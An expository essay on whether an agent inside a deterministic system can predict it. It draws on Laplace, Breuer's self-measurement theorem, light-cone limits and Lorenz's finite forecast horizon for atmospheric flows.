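# Whether a deterministic higher-level model of a system is useful to an agent inside it

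## What is the difference between a computable future and a predictable one?

A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws it obeys, fixes its complete state at every later time. Knowing those laws doesn't guarantee that a reasoner inside the system can predict what it will do next, because the reasoner has to measure, remember and calculate with a small portion of the world it is trying to forecast. Every human forecaster is in this position. In practice, forecasters ignore most of the detail. A meteorologist works with temperature and wind speed rather than individual molecules, and a driver planning a journey considers traffic rather than each of the other drivers. Whether such a coarse description can have deterministic laws of its own, and whether it helps the agent who relies on it, are questions for epistemology, the philosophy of physics and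 decision theory.

### Laplace's intelligence

The standard picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published it in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) he imagines an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to "submit these data to analysis", which means to solve the equations that follow from them. For such an intelligence nothing would be uncertain, and the future would be as open to view as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. (Laplace's list leaves out velocities, which Newtonian mechanics needs as well as positions. Readers usually supply them.)

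Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, distinguish three powers of Laplace's demon. The demon knows the system's true present state, knows the true rule that carries any state forward in time, and can apply that rule to any state, for any length of time, arbitrarily fast. A forecaster may have one of these powers and lack the others. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) makes nearly the same division, into data, laws and computation, and traces the failure of perfect prediction to shortfalls in all three.

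Laplace never supposed that people had these powers. He introduced the intelligence to explain why people need probability, and he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. On his view, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and "the only difference between them is that which comes from our ignorance". His main example of prediction was Alexis Clairaut's work on Halley's comet. Clairaut worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet's path without knowing the position of any molecule in it. After what Laplace describes as immense calculations, he predicted that the comet would next pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the comet's return as a confirmation.

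### Deterministic, computable, predictable

Earman (2006), in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*, defines determinism without reference to an observer. Determinism holds if, whenever two complete histories of the world that the laws allow agree in every respect at one moment, they agree at all moments. This concerns how the world evolves, and it can be true in a world that contains nobody to predict anything.

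Even Newtonian mechanics does not always satisfy the definition. One of Earman's counterexamples is a particle at rest at the top of a specially shaped hill of potential energy, V(x) = −(9/2)|x|^(4/3). Newton's equation allows the particle to stay there forever or to start moving in either direction at any later moment. Earman says that such forces do not occur in realistic situations. Determinism is a fair working assumption for the systems discussed here.

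A result is computable if some algorithm yields it in finitely many steps, with no limit on time or memory. Deterministic laws can fix a future that is not computable. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a wave in three dimensions whose amplitude is a computable function at time 0 and a continuous but non-computable one at time 1 (discussed in Ketland, 2000, *Re: non-computable waves*). The wave equation fixes the later amplitude completely, but no algorithm can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy. This is a mathematical construction and gives no reason to think that ordinary waves behave this way.

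Predictability, unlike determinism and computability, is relative to an agent, and neither of those properties guarantees it. An event is predictable for an agent if the agent can say beforehand what will happen, as accurately as it needs to, using the information and computation it actually has.

Frigg and colleagues use a model of the fish in a pond. If r is the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the density a week later is 4r(1 − r). This rule is deterministic and takes only simple arithmetic to apply. A pond that starts at r = 0.300 has a density of about 0.45 after eight weeks, while one that starts at r = 0.301 has a density of about 0.72. An agent who can count fish only to the nearest one per cent of capacity therefore has no useful forecast for the eighth week, even though the agent knows the exact rule.

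A computable future can still be unpredictable, because the definition of computability sets no limit on how long the computation takes. Suppose a program computes tomorrow's weather without error but takes two days to run. Tomorrow's weather is then computable, even though nobody who depends on that program can predict it.

Philosophers have often conflated determinism with predictability. Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of prediction, which Earman considers a confusion between what the world does and what someone can infer about it. *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* makes the related point that science's success in predicting many phenomena does not guarantee that all phenomena are predictable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism and predictability have no logical connection when the predictors are finite agents in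 the world. Parts of a world could be highly predictable even if its laws were not deterministic.

In *Determinism and predictability*, Van Kampen (1991) argues that the determinism usually credited to Laplace has no real content because it can be neither verified nor refuted, whereas predictability holds to a certain degree, which depends on the phenomena in question. His first claim is open to doubt. Earman describes determinism as a working rule in physics, by which researchers keep looking for further laws when the ones they have leave the outcome open, and such a rule can be useful without being testable. Van Kampen's second claim seems right, and it implies that an agent should ask whether it can predict a particular quantity to a given accuracy by a given deadline. That question usually has a single answer, unlike the general question of whether the world is predictable.

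### Predicting from outside and from inside

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish external prediction from embedded prediction. An external predictor is an observer who is not part of the universe and has perfect knowledge of its initial state and laws. Rummens and Cuypers assume that such an observer could in principle predict everything in a deterministic universe. An embedded predictor is a subsystem of the universe, such as a person or a computer. They define embedded predictability as the ability of some subsystem to predict all future events.

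Rummens and Cuypers argue that embedded predictability fails even without the practical limits of people and computers. They assume that the subsystem has unlimited storage, makes infinitely precise measurements and can calculate to any accuracy in a finite time.

Their argument relies on the fact that an embedded prediction is itself a physical event. Suppose that a predictor prints a 0 or a 1 to forecast whether another system will later choose 0 or 1. Call the printed digit P and the later choice A. In a deterministic universe the initial state U₀ fixes both, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some lawlike functions g and h. An external observer who wants to forecast the choice has a third quantity, its own prediction P*, and can set P* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. The embedded predictor has only P and A, and it succeeds only if P = A, a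 third equation in two unknowns whose values the first two equations have already settled. Whether the printed digit matches the choice therefore depends on the details of the laws and the situation. Determinism does not guarantee a match, and a system built to do the opposite of any prediction it receives prevents one.

This still leaves room for an agent to predict some events. Rummens and Cuypers define embedded predictability as the ability to predict all events, so a single unpredictable one defeats it. They give the orbit of Jupiter as an example of something that can be predicted from inside the universe. Calculating the orbit exerts a gravitational pull on the planet, but the pull is so small that astronomers can forecast Jupiter's position as if they stood outside the universe. No real agent needs to foresee everything, so the practical question is which other events the agent's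 predicting affects too little to matter.

Real agents also lack the unlimited powers that Rummens and Cuypers grant for the sake of argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the ordinary case by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. No clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as the things around her.

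Emmy's size matters most for prediction. Demski and Garrabrant argue that she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of her world because she is smaller than it. But they later note that a short description can specify a large world, so an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs. Emmy would then have Laplace's data and laws and lack only the analysis, but she still would not know what happens tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent in her position needs high-level models, in which the world contains tables and chairs.

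### Two ways of computing at a higher level

A high-level model of a gas leaves out detail contained in the gas's microstate, which is its complete, finest-grained state at one time. In classical physics, the microstate includes at least the position and velocity of every molecule. A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If each is treated as a point, its position and velocity take six numbers, so the whole litre takes about 10²³.

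The pressure is a single number, the force per unit area that the molecules exert on the wall as they bounce off it. For a dilute gas it equals (1/3)(N/V)m⟨v²⟩, where N is the number of molecules, V the volume, m the mass of one molecule and ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds. Swapping the velocities of two identical molecules changes the microstate but not the pressure, and an enormous number of microstates share any given pressure. A macrostate is a set of microstates that a description treats as the same, and a coarse-graining is the rule that assigns each microstate to its macrostate. Here the rule is to calculate the pressure and ignore everything else about the microstate.

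People who propose to compute physics "at a higher level" can mean two different things. Suppose two one-litre flasks of gas are at the same temperature, with a closed valve between them. The gas in one is at 200 kilopascals and in the other at 100. Someone is about to open the valve and wants to know the pressure once the gas has settled and returned to its original temperature.

One method is to simulate the microstate and then average. The forecaster follows all 7 × 10²² or so molecules through their collisions until the simulated gas settles, then applies the formula for pressure. Although the answer is coarse, the forecaster needs the full initial microstate and has to track it through every step.

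The other method is to apply a law directly to the macrostate. For equal volumes of dilute gas at the same temperature, the final pressure is the mean of the two starting pressures, (200 + 100)/2 = 150 kilopascals. The forecaster reads two gauges and does one calculation, without needing to know where any molecule is.

Only the direct method lets the agent do without the microstate, though it is easy to credit the other method with the same benefits. Frigg and colleagues give a clear example of the other method, which simulates first and coarsens afterwards. They divide the possible densities of the fish pond into 32 bins. To estimate how likely the density is to fall in each bin after two, four and eight weeks, they take 1,024 starting densities compatible with an observer's measurement, run the full rule on each, and count how many land in each bin. This accounts for uncertainty about the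 exact starting point, but it makes the calculation about a thousand times as long as for a single starting density.

The direct method is not always available. If the 32 bins are equally wide, a density in the lowest bin this week can land in any of the lowest four next week, depending on where in the bin it started, so the current bin does not determine the next one. For the flasks, the two pressures do determine the final pressure. A rule that determines the next macrostate from the present macrostate alone is a closed macro-law. Only some coarse-grainings have one.

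### Four tests of usefulness

Even if a system has a closed macro-law, a forecast from it is useful to an agent inside the system only if the agent can obtain the inputs, the answer comes before the event, the forecast is accurate about something the agent cares about, and it stays true when the agent uses it. Laplace's imagined intelligence easily meets the first two conditions, but Laplace doesn't consider anyone using its forecasts. For an agent in the world, any one of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold.

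An agent can get the inputs for the flasks from gauges. It has no way to get the position and velocity of every molecule, so it cannot run the full simulation even with a fast enough computer and the correct laws. The law is also an input, and somebody has to have discovered it.

Rummens and Cuypers require a prediction to appear at a definite time before the event. Otherwise, they point out, a predictor could succeed by waiting until the other system no longer had time to react, which would hardly count as prediction. An agent also needs enough time to act on the prediction. A correct storm warning that arrives a minute before the storm may leave no time to bring the boats in.

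A forecast has to be accurate about the quantity its user cares about. The forecast of 150 kilopascals doesn't describe any individual molecule, but someone who wants to know whether a flask will burst doesn't need it to. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, and that this is why our values survive when our picture of the fine detail changes. For example, people wanted warm houses before anyone knew what heat was, and still wanted them afterwards. "Everything" may be too strong, since a physicist waiting for a detector to click cares about one particle, but it is hard to deny that most of what people plan for is coarse. This favours coarse models, though it does not show that the coarse quantities an agent cares about are the ones that obey simple laws.

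The requirement that a forecast stay correct after it is used is the easiest to overlook, because it rarely matters in physics. The gas in the flasks does not respond to the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite case, a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road to make it wrong. Better surveying would not solve this problem. Less extreme cases are common. A report that a road will be clear at five o'clock may be correct when it is issued, then become false because drivers who believed it fill the road.

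## How much of the system's present state can an agent inside it know?

An agent stores what it knows in some part of the world, such as a brain, a notebook or a computer's memory. That part has fewer possible states than the whole, which limits how much of the present microstate the agent can know, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Counting states and records

A toy system of ten bits, each either 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. Three of the bits are the memory of an agent inside the system, and the agent learns about the system only by reading them. These three bits can hold 2³ = 8 different records, so each record is compatible with 1,024/8 = 128 microstates. An agent that reads its record perfectly still can't tell which of those 128 microstates the system is in.

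If all 1,024 microstates are possible, the agent knows nothing about the other seven bits, because each record occurs with all 2⁷ = 128 arrangements of them. A record carries information about its surroundings only if something, such as a measurement, rules out some of the combinations. Suppose a measurement copies three of the outside bits into the agent's memory. Immediately afterwards, the copy must match the original, so only 128 microstates are possible. That is 16 for each record, since the agent still doesn't know the four bits it didn't copy. No three-bit record can do better on average as long as the seven outside bits can take any values.

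Compression can help the agent record the outside state when the possible states are restricted. Suppose the seven outside bits are lamps that share a single switch, so they are either all on or all off. One bit of memory is then enough to record all seven, and the agent can know the entire microstate. If each lamp has its own switch, eight records can't distinguish all 128 arrangements, whatever code the agent uses. Compression still helps somewhat if some arrangements are much more likely than others. If seven of them account for 99 per cent of cases, the agent can give each of those its own record and use the eighth for the remaining 121. It will then know the exact arrangement in 99 per cent of cases, and in the rest it will know only that the arrangement is one of the 121.

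An agent has far too little memory to record the state of every molecule in a gas. Storing one bit about each molecule in a litre of air would take about three billion one-terabyte drives, and describing a molecule's position and velocity takes far more than one bit.

The universe might still be compressible, since a short description can specify a large world, as Demski and Garrabrant noted. The counting argument doesn't rule out an agent storing such a description, but the full microstate it specifies would not fit in the agent's memory.

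Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, give a related argument about machines that try to predict themselves in complete detail. Such a machine needs a representation of itself, but adding one makes the machine larger, so the representation must grow to cover the addition, and this repeats without end. The argument doesn't rule out a machine holding a full description of its fixed design, because programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. The regress is more convincing for the machine's changing state, which includes whatever the machine uses to make the prediction.

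### Breuer's theorem

Counting works when the number of states is finite, but in classical physics a position can take infinitely many values, so a small part of a system can have as many possible states as the whole. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved without counting that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

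The theorem assumes proper inclusion, which means that the observer is only part of the system and that something else in the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same. If s is a state of the whole system and R(s) is the part of s that describes the observer, then proper inclusion requires at least two different system states, s₁ and s₂, for which R(s₁) = R(s₂).

After a measurement, the observer can infer the state of the whole system only from its own state. That state, including its instrument reading and memories, is the same whether the system is in s₁ or s₂, so the observer draws the same conclusion in both cases. If that conclusion rules out s₁, it is wrong whenever the system is in s₁, and likewise for s₂. If it rules out neither, the observer has failed to tell them apart. *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* explains that,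 in the classical case, the problem arises because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that can vary) than the system containing it.

The lamps with a single switch show why the theorem needs to assume proper inclusion. If the agent's memory always matches the switch, nothing outside the agent can vary while the agent stays the same, so proper inclusion fails and the theorem does not hold.

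Breuer's result is very general, but it guarantees only one pair of states that the observer can't tell apart. The two might differ in the position of one molecule in a distant star, which wouldn't affect anything the observer wants to know. The theorem also leaves open whether an observer could know everything about some smaller system outside itself.

The two states in Breuer's proof differ outside the observer. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that an observer can't fully know its own state either, because every observer has some yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly in itself. He counts an observation of a property as perfect only if it is certain to give the right answer, whatever state the observed thing is in. He also assumes that an observer who can test for a property can test for its absence by swapping the roles of "yes" and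 "no". From this he derives the result with a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that conflicts with every item on a list.

### Learning about the past and the future

Most agents want to know about a particular thing outside themselves, such as a planet or a storm. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) examined how much a physical observer can learn about a separate object. Both observer and object consist of classical particles in a simplified physics called nomic toy theory. Each particle has a position and a momentum. When systems interact, the new positions and momenta are weighted sums of the old ones, plus constants. The theory is deterministic, so any remaining ignorance is not due to chance.

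What the observer can learn depends partly on what its record includes. The record may include the observer's complete physical state or only half of its variables, such as the positions of its particles but not their momenta.

How much an observer can know also depends on what it knows beforehand about its measuring apparatus. A kitchen scale can't be used to weigh flour if its starting reading is unknown. Gonda and colleagues consider an apparatus whose initial state is completely unknown, one for which half the variables are known, and one whose initial state is known exactly. They assume throughout that the observer knows how the interaction works and which initial states the apparatus could have had. They don't require this background knowledge to fit into the record, which is generous given the counting argument.

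Finally, the answer depends on whether the observer wants to know the object's state before or after the interaction. Gonda and colleagues use "prediction" to mean learning the state immediately after the interaction, which is the starting point for a longer forecast. They also consider repeatable measurements, which give the same result if immediately repeated. These provide information about both the earlier and later states at once.

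The table gives the most that an observer can learn in each case.

| Known about the apparatus beforehand | Observer's record | Object's state before | Object's state after | Both, by a repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half its variables | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Its complete state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half its variables | Half | Half | Half |
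| Half | Its complete state | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Either | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means a set of compatible variables, such as the positions of all the particles but none of their momenta. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, although the toy theory is classical.

The second row has the sharpest contrast between past and future. An observer that knows nothing about its apparatus can still learn the object's earlier state exactly, through an interaction that swaps the states of the object and the apparatus. The apparatus then holds the object's earlier state as the observer's record, but the object is left in the apparatus's old state, about which the observer knows nothing.

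No other interaction would let this observer predict the object's final state. If the apparatus and the object can start in any combination of states, and the interaction is reversible, then they can also end in any combination. So every record occurs alongside every possible final state of the object, just as every three-bit record occurred alongside every arrangement of the other seven bits. Prediction requires the same information to be in both the object and the observer's record at the end. Learning about the past requires it only in the record, so the interaction can erase it from the object.

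In the fourth row, the observer's record is its own complete state, and the observer can learn everything about the object's past or everything about the object's immediate future. If it uses a repeatable measurement to learn about both, it can learn at most half. So an observer's ignorance of itself is not the only source of these limits.

In the last row the limits disappear, but only for small enough objects. If the observer has 4n variables and its record covers half of them, it can learn the complete state of an object with up to 2n variables, but not of a larger object or of itself. No process in the toy theory can turn a poorly known apparatus into a better known one. Gonda and colleagues leave open how an observer comes to have an apparatus in a known state, but suggest that the answer may lie in thermodynamics, for example in the highly ordered state of the early universe.

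Real interactions are often nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the figure of one half to apply to ordinary agents. The argument against predicting with an unknown apparatus applies more widely, because it requires only reversible dynamics.

### The premise that nothing else exists

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that even if an agent with unlimited memory recorded every event it could ever find out about, those facts would not determine what happens next. She begins with Newtonian physics. Let C be a collection of events up to some time t, however large, and let e be an event a fraction of a second later. Newton's laws allow a world that contains every event in C but not e, because that world can also contain something outside C, such as another massive body whose gravity changes the forces where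 e would have occurred. To deduce e, the agent needs both C and the premise that C is all there is.

No observation supplies the premise that the bodies observed so far are all there are. An astronomer who has catalogued a million bodies knows only local facts, which are compatible with the existence of one more. Ismael points out that Laplace was careful to require that the intelligence he imagined know the position of everything in nature.

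Her argument is about strict deduction, which a practical forecaster doesn't need. An extra body that is light or far away will change very little, and a long run of accurate predictions is evidence that no large unseen body is nearby. Sometimes there is one, as astronomers found in 1846 when they discovered Neptune because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. An agent can therefore have good evidence for the premise that nothing else matters, but the premise could still be wrong.

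Special relativity seems at first to help, because no influence can travel faster than light. An event can be influenced only by events in its past light cone, which is the set of earlier events from which a signal could have reached it at the speed of light or slower. The state of a complete slice through that cone is enough to determine the event, so the agent would no longer need to assume anything about the rest of the universe.

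The agent has to make its forecast before the event, when its past light cone is smaller than the event's. Any slice large enough to determine the event includes places from which no signal has had time to reach the agent. For a forecast of events on Earth an hour from now, the relevant region extends about 1.1 billion kilometres in every direction, the distance light travels in an hour. That region includes the Sun, whose light takes about eight minutes to arrive. If the Sun flared four minutes ago, nobody on Earth can know yet, but the radiation will arrive in about four minutes.

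Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept this limit and illustrate it with Larry Niven's 1966 story *At the Core*. The centre of the galaxy has exploded, and a wave of deadly radiation is travelling towards Earth. The sky will look normal until the wave arrives, because no warning can outrun it. The hero finds out only because aliens have lent him a faster-than-light ship.

Ismael concludes that people conflate two claims under the name of determinism. The first is that the state of the universe across a complete slice of spacetime fixes everything that happens later, which is true in the standard deterministic theories. The second is that earlier events necessitate every event. This does not follow from the first, because at any point before an event, some of what is needed to fix that event lies outside that point's past.

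### Is the future open or only unknown?

Ismael rejects the description of the solar flare as something that has already happened, with the news still on its way. In special relativity, observers who are moving differently disagree about the order of events that are too far apart for light to connect them. The flare has not happened yet for a traveller who is passing the Earth now and heading away from the Sun at more than half the speed of light, and there is no objective fact about whether the traveller or an observer on Earth is right. Ismael infers that the flare is no more fixed than the future events it will help to bring about, so the limit is not purely a limit on knowledge.

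Ismael makes the same point about detail in a later article, *The Open Universe*. An agent could know every microscopic fact about its past light cone, and the laws would still allow indefinitely many futures. So the range of possibilities does not come merely from describing the world coarsely.

The laws and an agent's past light cone do not together entail what will happen next, and Ismael is right that this does not depend on what anyone knows. Whether the future is fixed depends on what "fixed" means. Ismael uses the word for what lies in an agent's causal past and cannot be affected by the agent's actions. The future is not fixed in that sense, but few people would have said it was. People who worry that the future is fixed usually mean that the total state of the universe allows only one future, and Ismael agrees that this is true in a deterministic universe.

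The disagreement between observers in relativity removes a reason for calling the flare fixed, but it doesn't give Ismael a reason for calling it open. If there is no objective fact that the flare has already happened, there is also no objective fact that it is still to come. The Newtonian version of her argument supports openness even less, because Newtonian physics puts all events into a single order in time. Ismael accepts that in such a universe there is a basis for saying that distant events are already there for the agent to find out about.

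Braddon-Mitchell and Miller ask what would make a limit on prediction more than "merely epistemic", that is, more than a limit on knowledge. They understand Ismael to mean that a limit qualifies if the laws of nature make the prediction impossible for any agent located in spacetime. Her limit meets that definition, but it is still a limit on access to information.

They also doubt that the light-cone limit explains why the future feels open. Humans have never been able to collect or process even the microscopic data within their own past light cones, so predicting the future in full was already impossible in practice. Learning that it is also impossible in principle does not help explain the feeling. This seems a good objection to one use of Ismael's argument about light cones, but the argument still establishes a limit on knowledge that no instrument could remove. Her wider case for an open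 future also relies on the way agents' choices interfere with their own predictions, which has nothing to do with the speed of light.

### Macrostates within reach

The agent with three bits of memory can record how many of the seven outside bits are 1, though not which ones. The count runs from 0 to 7, and three bits can store exactly eight different values. If the count is 3, the agent knows that without error but doesn't know which of the 35 possible arrangements is actual. Each count is a macrostate of the outside bits. Breuer's theorem allows the agent to know the macrostate exactly, because two microstates that an observer can't tell apart may belong to the same macrostate.

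The same is true of the two flasks of gas. A few digits are enough to record both pressures, and a gauge can supply them if its user knows the gauge's reading at zero pressure. The light-cone limit still applies, since no gauge can rule out an unseen disturbance that is about to break the glass. Most people would accept that risk for the minute or so that the gas takes to settle.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's argument about machines that represent themselves is also compatible with rough knowledge. They argue that a machine can't predict itself in complete detail, but note that people often have a good idea of what they will decide.

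Ismael goes further and suggests that agents usually lose little by working with macrostates. An agent that knows the large-scale state of its surroundings can expect ice to melt in warm water and cream to spread through coffee. She argues that more microscopic knowledge would seldom improve such predictions, because microscopic variables are sensitive to too many influences to be a reliable guide. This is plausible for ice and coffee, but it doesn't help with the fish pond, where density is already a coarse quantity and an error of 0.001 in the starting value spoils the forecast for the eighth week.

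## How far ahead can a forecast reach from imperfect measurements?

In the fish pond, an error of 0.001 in the starting density grows to about 0.27 by the eighth week. The error may shrink in one week and almost quadruple in another, but in the long run it doubles about once a week on average. Eight doublings turn 0.001 into 0.256, which is close to the actual figure. An agent that knows how fast errors grow in a system can therefore estimate, before making any forecasts, how long they will stay useful.

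### Exponential error growth

Suppose a forecaster measures some quantity with an initial error δ and can tolerate an error of up to ε. The prediction horizon is the time T after which the forecast's error exceeds ε. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average, so after a time t the error is about δe^(λt). The growth rate λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) obtains the horizon by setting the error at time T equal to the tolerance, δe^(λT) = ε. Taking logarithms gives

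T = (1/λ) ln(ε/δ).

Errors double every D = (ln 2)/λ, so the horizon also equals D × log₂(ε/δ), the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings the forecaster can tolerate.

If errors double every two days and the forecaster can tolerate a hundredfold increase, the forecast can run for log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate add ten doublings, or only about 20 days. Extending the horizon from 13 days to 27 requires measurements a hundred times as accurate, and doubling it again to 53 days requires a further ten-thousandfold improvement.

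Slower error growth helps much more than better measurement. If the forecaster can switch to a quantity whose errors double every four days instead of every two, the horizon doubles with no improvement in relative accuracy.

The formula applies only while the error is small compared with the quantity's whole range, and it assumes the forecaster's model is exact. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) points out that the less accurate a weather model is, the sooner its forecasts lose the information in the starting conditions.

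The growth rate is also only an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a three-variable model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. A small uncertainty hardly grows from some starting states but soon ruins the forecast from others. Weather services find out which kind of state the atmosphere is in by running an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is predictable.

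### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon, because each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some deterministic fluid flows do have a limit, which makes them "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Under his proposal, two states of such a flow that differ by a small error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the initial error does not lengthen that time.

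His argument depends on these flows having eddies of many sizes, with errors growing faster in the smaller ones. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted in a 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the turbulence below the clouds faster still.

Suppose a forecaster observes every eddy larger than 100 kilometres perfectly and knows nothing about the smaller ones. Errors spread from the small eddies to those of 100 kilometres, then to those of 200, and so on up to the size of a weather system. If the forecaster observes everything down to 50 kilometres, the errors must also spread from 50-kilometre eddies to 100-kilometre ones. This extra step takes less time than any of the later ones, so going from 100 to 50 kilometres extends the forecast by less than going from 200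 to 100 did.

Palmer gives an example with a seven-day forecast horizon. If errors grow twice as fast each time the scale halves, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the horizon, the next adds 1.75, and no number of halvings can extend it beyond 14 days.

Turbulence theory gives a slightly different ratio. An eddy of size ℓ with a typical velocity difference v across it turns over in a time of about ℓ/v. *Predictability*, a survey of research on chaos and complexity, treats the time an error needs to spread from eddies of size ℓ/2 to eddies of size ℓ as proportional to this turnover time. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, v is proportional to ℓ^(1/3). The turnover time is then proportional to ℓ/ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3), and each halving of scale multiplies it by 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63. If the step to the largest eddies takes a time τ, the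 whole climb from infinitely small scales takes

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

For example, if τ is five days, the horizon can't exceed about 13.5 days. Halving the smallest observed scale ten times, from 4,000 kilometres to about 4 kilometres, gives a horizon of 99 per cent of that limit. Observing all the smaller scales too would add about three hours if any error remained.

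This is compatible with determinism, because an initial error of exactly zero would still give a perfect forecast. But the horizon does not approach infinity as the error approaches zero. No embedded agent can make its error exactly zero, so the finite horizon applies to it.

### Is the atmosphere such a flow?

The sum is finite only because small eddies turn over faster than large ones, which depends on how the flow's energy is distributed among scales. The energy spectrum, E(k), describes this distribution, where k is large for small eddies. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time of an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^((3−p)/2). In Kolmogorov's theory, p = 5/3.

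| Energy spectrum | Effect of halving the scale on turnover time | Longest possible horizon |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | × 0.63 | 2.7τ |
| k^(−7/3) | × 0.79 | 4.8τ |
| k^(−3) | × 1 | No limit |

With a k^(−3) spectrum, every halving adds the same time, so the horizon grows without limit, though only logarithmically, as in the exponential formula. Leung's *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* reports that Lorenz compared the first two spectra and extrapolated to the third.

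Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* says the primary objection is to this choice of spectrum, because both theory and observation favour k^(−3) at the scale of large weather systems. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, similarly reports that statistical models of turbulence suggest an intrinsic limit to predictability in three dimensions but none in two.

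Despite this objection, the atmosphere may still have a finite horizon. Its observed spectrum is close to k^(−3) for large systems but changes to about k^(−5/3) below roughly 400 kilometres. By Lorenz's reasoning, an error spreads from the smallest eddies to those of 400 kilometres in a finite time. It then reaches the largest systems in only a few more steps of about equal duration. The total time is longer than 2.7τ but still finite.

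Viscosity, or friction between molecules, smooths out eddies below a certain size, and *Predictability* explains that the doubling time of errors then stops getting shorter. A forecaster whose errors were already smaller than that could again extend the horizon indefinitely by measuring better, but each improvement would add very little time. If errors in the smallest eddies doubled every second, a thousandfold improvement would add about ten seconds.

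*The real butterfly effect* (2014) defends Lorenz's result only for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity dominates. Mathematicians don't know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a strictly finite forecast horizon.

Forecasters' measurements miss clouds and gusts that fall between weather stations, and the resulting errors are far too large for viscosity to remove. Pielke, Shen and Zeng, replying to Palmer in Physics Today, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas because viscosity would damp so small a disturbance. They may be right about the butterfly, but their argument doesn't apply to these larger errors.

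### Clouds, weather systems and seasons

Individual clouds can be forecast only hours ahead. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors in detailed physics-based simulations first grow in areas of rising, condensing air. Within 6 to 12 hours, the forecast pattern of clouds in those areas bears no relation to the true one. The errors then spread outwards with the air flowing from the cloud tops and with waves in the atmosphere, and after about two weeks they reach even the largest weather patterns.

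Selz and Craig also tested whether better measurements keep extending the horizon. They used ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service helped to develop. They ran small ensembles for 45 days, reducing the initial uncertainty in stages from its present level to a thousandth of that. They defined the horizon as the time when the variance of high-altitude wind within an ensemble reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. At first the horizon lengthened steadily as the uncertainty fell. Below about a tenth of the present uncertainty, further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A higher variance threshold would give a longer horizon. The test did not include the most detailed version of ICON, with a 2.5-kilometre grid, because it required too much computing power.

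Other estimates for large-scale weather are somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one study that found mid-latitude forecasts would stay skilful for about 15 days if initial errors fell to a tenth of their present size. Simulations detailed enough to represent large storm clouds gave 17 days for the mid-latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics, and ensemble averages stayed skilful for up to about 23 days. For Indian monsoon rainfall, Encyclopedia.pub reports a limit of 20 days in an atmospheric model and 22 in one that includes the ocean.

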